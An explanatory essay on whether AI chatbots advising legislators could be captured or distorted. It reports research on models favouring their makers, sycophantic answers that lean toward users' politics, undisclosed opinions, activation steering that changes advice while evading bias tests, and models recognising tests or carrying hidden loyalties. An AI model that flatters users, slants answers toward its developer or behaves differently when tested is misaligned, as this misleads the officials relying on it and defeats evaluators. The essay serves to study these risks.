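AI has caused the most trouble so far in bill drafting, though the workload of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel was growing long before chatbots arrived. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 10,564 in 2023–24 (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). Nearly four-fifths of that increase had happened by the end of the 2021–22 Congress, about a month after ChatGPT's release. The office also prepares many bills that nobody introduces, and in 2023–24 it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in total.

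Burke's figures don't show a lasting AI surge either. The much-quoted 72% rise in requests covers only the first 60 days of 2025. In March 2026, Burke reported 23,239 requests for the first 13 months, up from 21,979 in the same part of the previous Congress. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* noted that this is a rise of 5.7%.

The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 78 by March 2026, but the share with less than ten years' service rose from 40% to 58% over the same period. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the experts on an area of law must both draft the bills in that area and teach the newcomers. Time they spend fixing bad drafts delays both jobs.

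AI drafts tend to contain small errors with serious consequences. One person who works with the office described a bill that defined "state" as only the 50 states, which could exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, warned that wrong references to existing statutes would introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

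The claim that fixing AI drafts takes the lawyers longer than starting afresh comes from one unnamed person who advised the office on technology and spoke to Politico. Burke, more cautiously, said the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" and that text from outsiders, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. Part of this problem is older than chatbots, since lobbyists were already sending in clumsy drafts. Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber.

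Optimists mainly reply that offices are using AI at the wrong stage. TaxProf Blog contrasts today's chatbot drafts with the methods of Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Hussey questioned committee staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before writing the text. On this view, an aide should have the chatbot ask similar questions, then bring the lawyers a clear plan instead of 40 pages of text that imitates a statute. This workflow seems right to me, but it depends on aides choosing the slower method when a single prompt can produce a bill that looks finished.

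The lawyers could use AI too. They already have the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. A group of staff is evaluating Copilot. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the comparison tool, sees "a complete incongruency" in letting members and interest groups write with AI while the lawyers can't use commercial models.

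To reduce its backlog, the office created a "formatting only" track in 2025 for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. This gives its lawyers more time for offices that want their advice, but it also lets a member introduce a bill that a chatbot or a lobbyist wrote and no House lawyer has examined.

### Lobbyists have the same tools

Anything a legislator's aide can do with a chatbot, a lobbyist can do too. The Brennan Center essay opens with an advertisement claiming that software can read the annual defence bill, which runs to more than 2,500 pages, and pick out the parts that matter to each of a lobbyist's clients in seconds. Gongwer tells readers of its blog for Ohio lobbyists that AI can cut the time it takes to write polished testimony or a polished amendment from hours to minutes.

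AI makes legislators less dependent on lobbyists only if it helps legislators more than it helps lobbyists. Suppose an office has 100 hours of its own and a lobbyist offers 20 hours of research, adding a fifth to what the office can do. If AI doubles what the office achieves in an hour and the lobbyist works as before, the lobbyist's research adds only a tenth. If AI also doubles the lobbyist's output, the research adds a fifth again, and if AI quadruples the lobbyist's output, it adds two-fifths.

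Lobbyists can buy specialised software without waiting for a House security review, and because they follow only a few issues, they are more likely than congressional staff to spot a model's mistakes. They also have more money. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, while the House Office of the Legislative Counsel asked for $18.4 million for its entire operation in fiscal year 2026.

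Optimists reasonably answer that the first researcher is worth more than the fiftieth. A trade association already has people who read the whole defence bill, so software only lets them finish sooner. Kent Roe, a South Dakota legislator, shares about 60 legislative staffers with the rest of the legislature, so a chatbot lets him look into questions he would otherwise have dropped. More output also may not bring lobbyists much more influence, because members have limited time for meetings. A lobbyist who writes ten times as many briefs won't get ten times as many appointments. *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* (Ackley) reports that lobbyists themselves expected that influencing lawmakers would still require a personal touch.

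This answer is most convincing for part-time state legislators and weakest for congressional committees, which already have specialists and face the best-funded lobbyists. One way to check the optimists' claim is to track how much bill text state legislatures copy from lobbyists. Poorly staffed legislatures copy the most, so if AI is making them more independent, copying should fall fastest in those that adopt AI most.

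Congress could also hire more experts. Kosar asked why it was leaning on the technology industry for brain power "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year. Wilson and other advocates say that AI should add to staff, not replace them, but budget-cutters could easily cite a chatbot that costs a dollar per bill as a reason not to fund more experts or a new office.

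The claim that an AI advisor serves no client is least credible on bills about AI. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 such bills in roughly the first half of 2026. An aide who uses a chatbot to check a lobbyist's claims about one of them may be relying on a product made by the lobbyist's employer.

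## The case that whoever controls the model controls the advice

Four companies make the chatbots that Congress has cleared for official work. A lobbyist can advise only the offices that agree to a meeting, but a chatbot's maker reaches every office that uses it, on any subject the staff ask about. People who fear capture therefore argue that a small bias in one model would affect advice in hundreds of offices, and that the companies that could introduce it are among those Congress is trying to regulate.

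A shared AI adviser can shift votes even if it is no more slanted than the human advisers it replaces, because no other adviser offsets its slant. Suppose 40 members have no view on 100 obscure amendments and vote as their advisers suggest, casting 4,000 votes in total. If they have 40 different advisers, half of whom side with industry on 60% of the amendments and half on 40%, the votes split evenly. If all 40 members use one model that sides with industry on 60%, industry wins 2,400 votes and loses 1,600. Real members don't follow advice this closely, so the effect would depend on how far they do.

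The fear of a single source of advice is older than AI. A former senior civil servant told Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, that British ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who had a "monopoly on advice". Those officials worked for the British state, but Dunn argues that ministers now risk depending on software built in the US and China. AI tools helped analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 spending review, and a language model wrote part of an act of parliament.

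### What the companies want from Congress

AI companies have a large stake in new laws. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure was 26% of all federal lobbyists. Microsoft hired 63 of them, Meta 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI. Their count includes lobbying on data centres and driverless cars, and anyone who reported AI even once among many other subjects, so it is a better measure of how widely AI lobbying has spread than of how hard anyone lobbied.

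In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, including one current and one former congressional staffer, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Most of the specialists feared that the AI industry would secure weak regulation or none. Fifteen of the interviews mentioned that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, and nine mentioned that they do so by managing information. Wei and colleagues call both forms of "information capture", because they shape what policymakers know. But most of the specialists did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy.

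Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. These mechanisms range from lobbying to self-serving readings of copyright law. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, much of this would count as influence rather than capture, since a news story about lobbying can't show that policy moved against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

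A company's chatbot could make the company's case to an aide without a lobbyist. But a company that deliberately slanted its chatbot's answers about AI bills would run a serious risk, because rivals, reporters and researchers can ask the same model the same question, and the committees that write the company's rules would see any scandal. A slight slant is less risky for the company, and it also does the most damage through repetition.

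### Where someone can change an answer

Between a model's first training and the reply on an aide's screen, there are at least five places where someone can alter the advice.

The developer first trains the model on a vast body of text, then adjusts its behaviour with examples, ratings and written principles. Governments can intervene at this stage. Dunn notes that Chinese law requires chatbots such as DeepSeek to uphold "core socialist values".

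A company can also shape a model's advice through the system instructions, text it puts before a user's question that the user doesn't normally see. Elon Musk's company xAI at one time instructed its chatbot, Grok, to "avoid giving any answers that are woke". *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) describes another case, from February 2025, in which xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's instructions to exclude sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

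*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that one line of instructions can have a large effect on which AI model a language model favours. The researchers gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write the name of one of two AI models beside each. On its public website, OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured itself over Claude in 90% of its choices, and over Gemini in 98%. Through the interface that software developers use, where no instruction told GPT-4o which model it was, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, close to chance. Adding a line that told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT brought the preference back. When the line told GPT-4o it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. Matching names to words is very different from writing policy memos, but the researchers also found self-preference when models assessed job candidates and AI technologies.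 Telling the models to be neutral left Gemini's bias unchanged.

Many chatbots also search the web and write from what they find, so the choice of sources is a third point of control. Grok once looked up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Dunn reports that a Google search for "Biden dementia" produced an AI summary of the former president's cognitive problems, while "Trump dementia" produced none, though such results vary. Aides can check the facts in a summary they see, but they have little reason to notice that a summary is missing.

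The fourth place is the version that an office's staff get. The House's Copilot declines to criticise a party, politician or political group, according to the Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One staffer shared a reply in which it refused to write tweets attacking either Democrats or Republicans. An aide can see that Copilot has refused and can open another chatbot. The rule is the same for both parties but may not affect them equally. The party out of power spends more of its time criticising, and the software has to distinguish criticism of a bill from criticism of the party behind it.

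Chen (2026) reports in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* that Senate policy bars any AI system that can open internal drives, email or Teams chats on its own, which rules out agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The policy has a sound security reason. But it also keeps Senate offices from using the tools at the centre of the debate on AI safety, as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. Staff who write rules for AI agents without using them at work may have to rely more on what the makers tell them.

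### Choosing and paying for the adviser

The last point of control is procurement. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that in March 2024 the House's Chief Administrative Officer removed the commercial version of Copilot from all House Windows devices and blocked it. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House announced its Copilot deal eighteen months later. By then Microsoft had promised versions that met the government's security requirements. Officials saw Copilot as a natural fit because the chamber already ran on Microsoft software. According to Wilson's testimony, Microsoft also delivers the Copilot training that the House arranges for staff. So one administrative office blocked an AI advisor and later made it the easiest one to get, and no member had to vote on either decision.

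Price can also determine who controls an assistant. Redbox, the British civil service's own AI assistant, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026) links its end to products such as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which had become free to many departments. Redbox ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government had never controlled their training, but in winding Redbox down it also gave up control of the instructions and features around the model.

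In August 2025, the agency that buys for the US federal government signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini for almost nothing. A company may offer such a price simply to win customers who will pay full price later. The offer can still narrow the choice of advisers, because an office that has to justify its spending will find it hard to pay for an independent tool when a famous one is almost free.

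Buyers have power as well. Congress can drop a supplier, ask for different settings or let offices choose for themselves, and some offices already subscribe to chatbots outside the House's Microsoft deal. This weakens the capture argument as long as offices choose different models and can tell when one is slanted.

People who can change a model's answers don't necessarily do so. A developer could bias a model to protect its business. An executive branch with leverage over developers could press them to bias their models. Outsiders could fill the web with text that models repeat. The best evidence so far concerns developers.

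### How models treat bad news about their makers

Finke and Casper tested whether models are more favourable to the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, most of them from The New York Times or the link-sharing site Hacker News. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether the article was correct or what it said about the chief executive, and a few demanded a single recommendation. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company in the story. Finke and Casper had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

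Comparing average scores would be misleading, since some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favourable to every company. Finke and Casper's measure, partiality, corrects for both. As an invented example on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose Grok scores 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on stories about other companies, a gap of 0.10. Models with no tie to any of these companies score 0.45 on the xAI stories and 0.50 on the others, a gap of −0.05. Grok's partiality is the difference between the two gaps, 0.15. A partiality of 0 means no favouritism, while 1 means a model is wholly favourable to its maker and wholly unfavourable to every other company.

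| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are statistically significant, and the last three are not. Chance alone would produce any one of the first four less than once in 100,000 tries. On the five-point scale, xAI's partiality is about 0.6 points and OpenAI's is about 0.14. Nobody would notice a difference of 0.14 in a single conversation, and finding it took thousands of scored answers.

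Congress has approved chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the four companies with a significant result, and from Google, which showed no favouritism. Finke and Casper left out Microsoft because too few of its own models were available.

One answer shows what favouritism might look like to an aide. Asked whether an article on OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's newest model answered no, calling the claim unsubstantiated and pointing out that OpenAI faced lawsuits for scraping data itself. A fair-minded analyst might have made the same points, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the bias. Finke and Casper picked it because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek.

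A model can also show favouritism by doubting some stories more than others. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether the article was genuine in 22% of their answers on stories about Anthropic, but only 9% on stories about other companies. However, two of the Claude models sometimes told users that Anthropic had made them and that their analysis therefore deserved some scepticism. No other model in the study did this.

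Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes. First, a company may have wanted the behaviour. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be even-handed, but also quite cautious about causing Anthropic reputational harm. Second, a company may have produced the behaviour by accident, for example by training on text that its own employees wrote. Third, a model may have learned to protect its maker in order to protect itself. Only a deliberate choice would count as capture, and the study's results don't show which cause is responsible. The word-association experiment makes accident more plausible, because no company would deliberately train its model to prefer a rival whenever a line of text identifies the model as that rival.

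Among the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest models showed the least. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro. The companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from Claude models included a statement that the user might be testing them. In principle, someone could also give a model a hidden loyalty to a particular person or organisation, and ordinary use would not reveal it.

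### Whose opinion a user gets on policy

Most bills have nothing to do with an AI company's reputation. For these, the closest evidence comes from Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*. The five researchers, all at Amazon, put 220 questions with no agreed answer to six models. Fifty were about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The others covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. Each question came with two opposing positions, and the researchers asked it in four ways, which they call framings:

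- In the forced choice, the model had to pick one of the two positions. Pradhan and colleagues treated this as the model's own position.
- In advocacy, the user asked for the strongest argument for one position.
- In the hypothetical, the user said that someone had asked them the question, said which way they leaned, and asked for help thinking it through.
- In advice, the user faced the decision personally, said which way they leaned, and asked for the same help.

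Except in the forced choice, the researchers asked every question once for each side and repeated this three times. Two other AI models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the tested model's own position. Own influence, the average of the two sides' scores, measures how strongly the tested model's position comes through whatever the user thinks. Ask influence, half the difference between those scores, measures how far the reply follows the user.

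When forced to choose on student debt, for example, xAI's Grok 4.6 rejected cancellation. It then argued against cancellation both to a user who leaned towards it and to one who leaned against it, scoring +4 each time, so its own influence was 4 and its ask influence was 0. A model that agreed with each user would score +4 and −4, for an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that scored +3 and −1 would have an own influence of 1 and an ask influence of 2.

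In advocacy, all six models argued whichever side the user requested, with an average ask influence of 3.87. They differed sharply in the hypothetical, and the table gives their averages on the public-policy questions.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
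| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly built on what the user already believed. Grok argued for its own view far more than the others. Sonnet and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%, so Muse had strong leanings that its usual answers didn't show, while Sonnet mostly had none.

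For a legislator's office, GPT, Grok and Sonnet are three different kinds of adviser. GPT behaves much like the lobbyist Hall and Deardorff describe, who helps members pursue goals they already have. Grok is closer to an opinionated colleague, and Sonnet to a cautious research service. If an IT office replaced one with another to save money, it would also change how much members' views get challenged, probably without meaning to.

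This evidence weakens the capture argument for ordinary policy. Five of the six models hardly pushed their own views on policy, though all six pushed much harder on moral dilemmas. But Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, because every model could argue either side when asked. If a model defers to its users because of how its maker trained it, the maker can change that in the next version.

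Users would often not know they were hearing a model's own opinion. Across all subjects in the hypothetical, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the model held the opposite view, compared with 16% when it agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed this most often, in 42% of its critical replies, while Muse never did.

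In the three models with downloadable weights, the researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that showed whether the model agreed with the user, and then pushed the model in the opposite direction. Qwen's average reply in the hypothetical moved from 1.29 points in favour of its own position to 1.76 points against it. Qwen still argued almost any side when asked to advocate. Anyone able to alter a model's weights might therefore change its advice while it still passed a common test for political bias, which is to ask for the case on each side.

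The experiment used one English wording for each framing, and every user stated a leaning, so a legislative assistant who asks a neutral question might get a different kind of answer. The scores came from AI judges, and Pradhan and colleagues had no human ratings to check them against. Neither they nor Finke and Casper can say what any company intended. Neither study involved a legislature, so neither shows whether a tilt of this size would change a bill or a vote.

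### Pressure from the executive branch

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argue that a president's administration has its own motives to influence what Congress reads. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial models as everyone else, so a change a company made to please the White House could also reach the staff who oversee the White House.

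The government has many ways to put pressure on AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. The Commerce Department controls export licences for AI chips, and the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that nobody would have to give an order. A company that expects a friendly model to win contracts or speed up approvals may tilt the model in the government's favour, much as other regulated firms learn to anticipate what their regulators want.

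Their precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found the pressure unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

The Trump administration has shown that it will punish an AI company. When Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk" and ended its $200 million contract, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, which had no information from after May 2024, according to TechRadar's "Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available". The Treasury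 and the health department also dropped Claude.

This dispute was about how the government could use Claude, not what Claude told its users. It also shows that a company can refuse a powerful customer and accept the loss. The Senate left Claude off its approved list around the same time, but no evidence links that choice to the president's order.

Another Trump order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", does address models' output. It tells agencies to buy models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Dunn reads it as a plan to build the administration's principles into the technology. The order doesn't cover purchases by Congress, but a company may find it cheaper to train one model for both Congress and the agencies. Dillingham and colleagues cite no case in which a company tilted a model's political answers to please a president, so for now their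 argument rests on incentives.

Those incentives also affect who would catch a biased model. Government testers have good reason to look for a model that favours its maker or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the administration they work for. That is why Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to have its own evaluators.

### Text planted for models to find

An outsider can influence a chatbot's answers without access to the model or the company. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, asked four widely used chatbots hundreds of questions, in five languages, about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Dunn, nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources that the researchers attributed to Russian intelligence. Dunn explains that a government or company can set up large numbers of websites that few people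 will ever read, in the hope that models will absorb their content. Because AI companies don't disclose their training data, outsiders can rarely tell whether this has worked.

A citation is weak evidence of influence, because some questions about the war call for Russia's stated position and a chatbot can cite a source to dispute it. The test shows that such material reaches users, but not that anyone planted it successfully or that it changed the conclusions.

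Domestic interest groups could influence chatbots' answers without fake websites. A railway association that wants chatbots to repeat its estimate of what a rail-safety bill would cost could publish the figure in a clear report and get member companies to repeat it on their own sites. If the bill is obscure, these may be the only pages that discuss its cost. If a chatbot then gives an aide the figure without naming the source, the aide gets the same information subsidy as from the association's own brief, but can't see who paid for it.

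## The case that error and flattery distort advice with no one steering

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that put high rates on some very poor countries that buy few American goods. Outside observers worked out the formula behind the rates. Several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix a trade deficit, along with warnings that it was crude. AlgorithmWatch offers this as a possible case of chatbots influencing a government, but acknowledges that nobody can prove it. If officials did get the formula from a chatbot, it could have shaped policy without any company or lobby intending that.

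Some observers think most of the danger in AI advice comes from error and flattery that no one directs. Models give flattering answers, fill gaps in information with guesses, and present common assumptions as facts. On this view, a legislature could get bad advice for years without anyone intending it.

### Answers that lean the user's way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Several of the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested, for example, built on whatever position the user stated. Developers don't have to intend this. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this training can make sycophancy worse. An aide may also trigger it without stating an opinion. The same paper tests three cues: contested terms, slanted premises and facts about the user. A question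 about how the "death tax" hurts family farms contains the first two.

AlgorithmWatch tested a model with a prompt written as if by a policy analyst who was preparing for a committee hearing in the German parliament and wanted replies to two emails. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, a leading Social Democrat, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat chancellor. Both emails asked what the evidence on AI regulation "most strongly supports". The model's draft reply to Esken's office said that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its draft to Merz's office said that it favoured caution. Both expressed medium confidence.

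AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different opinions. Esken's office said it supported strong rules, while Merz's office worried about the cost of complying with them. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The party, the stated opinion or both could have changed the answer. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that it wanted to illustrate a risk, not to measure how common it is.

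In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of the user's opinion. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news items on US policy dilemmas, each with evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment on them. The prompts included the user's political type (such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives"), the user's opinion of the news, both, or neither. Three AI judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

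All 13 models moved towards the position that the label suggested, even when the user had given no opinion. The two most responsive moved by as much as 9 points for conservative users and 7 for left-leaning ones. Models that reacted strongly to labels tended to react weakly to opinions. Kimi K2.5, one of the two, even leaned away from whatever opinion the user expressed, so a test that used only stated opinions would have made it look robust. The judges also flagged one-sided answers:

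| What the model knew about the user | Answers that treated one side as the only defensible one | Answers that left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political type | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

A legislator's office can easily supply a label by accident. AlgorithmWatch notes that official prompting guides often recommend adding context, such as which minister a text is for. Labels were also flagged less often than opinions, so a reader would have more trouble noticing the lean.

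Fu and colleagues asked models for opinions on the news rather than for research, and did not test Claude or Gemini. However, *AI Pandering* (2026) reports similar behaviour in ChatGPT and Grok. Simulated users with different political personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations, and the confidence they expressed in the same facts varied with the user.

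### What a user can learn from a flatterer

Users who know that a chatbot flatters them can try to allow for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use economic theory to examine how far this helps. The AI in their model knows more than the user about some fact that affects the user's interests, such as how well a policy works. It aims both to be accurate and to make users feel that they are well off. The second aim gives it a reason to shade its answers towards what the user would like to be true, so the answers lean towards the user's politics and vary less with the facts.

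An invented example, much simpler than the theory, shows why both changes matter. A member who favours a rail-safety bill guesses that it would save 50 lives a year, when the true figure is 30. The chatbot corrects the guess by only half as much as the evidence warrants, to 40, then adds 20 because the member wants the bill to work, and so answers 60.

A naive member believes the answer and ends up further from the truth than before. A sophisticated member, who knows how the chatbot skews its answers, subtracts the 20, doubles the remaining distance from 50 and arrives at 30. But chatbots' answers also vary by chance. If this one could be off by 5 in either direction, the doubling increases that error to 10, and the member knows only that the bill would save between 20 and 40 lives. An unskewed answer with the same random error would have narrowed the range to 25 to 35.

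Egorov and Sonin reach both conclusions for users in general. Sophisticated users filter out an adviser's predictable bias but still learn less than they would from an unbiased adviser. Naive users mistake flattery for information, and their factual beliefs become more polarised and radical. Better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice. If that holds for real chatbots, a committee specialist would get better answers than a part-time state legislator with no staff, even though the legislator needs them more.

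Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion does the least harm when people's political preferences match their beliefs, and the most when the two diverge. Their theory differs from the familiar idea of an echo chamber, where the danger is hearing what one already believes. Suppose one member supports a subsidy for a local factory and is sure it works, while another supports it but suspects it wastes money. The first needs little reassurance, but the second wants a lot and is also the one whose vote an honest answer might have changed.

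Experimental evidence suggests that people cope with flattery fairly well. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, the chats brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. An AI instructed to flatter more weakened the effect, but it did not leave people significantly further apart than with no AI.

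Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and keep the information. Participants who seldom used AI converged less, as one would expect if they were more naive. Their findings are the best evidence against the fear of flattery, but they don't cover the member who doubts the factory subsidy, because a participant's leaning could reflect both wishes and beliefs. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, although the chats slightly improved accuracy on tasks that had a correct answer.

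### Arguments from unexpected sources

Aides may also ask a chatbot to judge someone else's argument, such as a lobbyist's brief. AlgorithmWatch had Claude Sonnet 4 rate, from 0 to 1, an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research centre, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. According to the model's explanation, it was "highly implausible" that the foundation would take this position. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded its opponents.

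Loi ran this test and gives the full record in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). With no source named, the argument scored 0.72, so the foundation's name lowered the rating by more than the institute's name raised it. But the model gave all these ratings in one conversation where it could see its earlier answers, so part of the gap may come from comparing one source with the next. The source made no difference in eight of the 26 conversations. In another conversation, the rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on government borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for supporting the limit. The model treated the change of side as a sign of strength.

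Loi then ran a larger, preregistered study, with each request in a separate conversation. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI 0.64 when it came from College Republicans and 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an antiwar group. It rated a civil-rights argument almost the same from either group. GPT-4o showed no such effect larger than 0.05.

Loi thinks models should consider sources, because who makes a claim is real evidence when the claim is hard to check. But Loi objects that models confuse the strength of an argument with the likelihood that the named source would make it. This could lead them to undervalue some of the testimony most useful to a legislator. If a railway association concedes that a safety rule would be cheap, an aide should take notice, but a chatbot might mark the argument down because railways usually say the opposite.

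### Invented reasons for unusual bills

A model that lacks information often supplies something plausible. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested for this using official Romanian memoranda that explain the purpose of proposed laws. They gave six models descriptions of 15 proposals on labour, criminal and administrative law, without the memoranda, and told each model to write the most likely explanation in Romanian. Each model attempted every proposal five times, for a total of 450 answers. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the real memoranda.

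| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Facts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on proposals that carried out EU directives or amended procedures, where the reasons follow a standard pattern. These averaged 4.53 for closeness. The models did worst, averaging 3.93, on proposals with particular local motives, such as one that set aside money for a single religious institution. Lucau and Voicu report that for these the models gave general-purpose reasons with no basis in the actual politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 often found the right kind of argument but attached a wrong date or a nonexistent article number to it. Lucau and Voicu call this a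 "competence trap" because a fluent, properly formatted memo discourages an aide from checking it.

The study concludes that legislators should worry less about ideological bias than about models' ignorance of local politics. It can't support that comparison because none of its measures tests for ideology, and none counts invented reasons. The main evidence is a gap of 0.6 points between the easiest and hardest proposals in a sample of only 15. The judge never gave a score below 3, and it tended to favour longer answers.

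The benchmark is also a problem, because an official memorandum gives the reasons that a bill's sponsors are willing to state in public. A model could get full marks for repeating those reasons and lose marks for working out why the sponsors really wanted the money for that institution.

The pattern is still believable. The expert panel at George Mason University also found models weak at predicting how interested parties would react to a bill. Mistakes may do less harm on better-documented subjects. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots taught people in Britain as much about politics as searching the web did. But the bills least written about are often the ones few people are watching.

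### Accidents that suit someone

People who fear capture reply that a distortion can favour someone even if nobody planned it, and that whoever gains has a reason to leave it alone. For example, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models from three companies to advise 36,300 invented voters in Japan's 2026 election. For voters with left-leaning policy positions, all five converged on the Japanese Communist Party.

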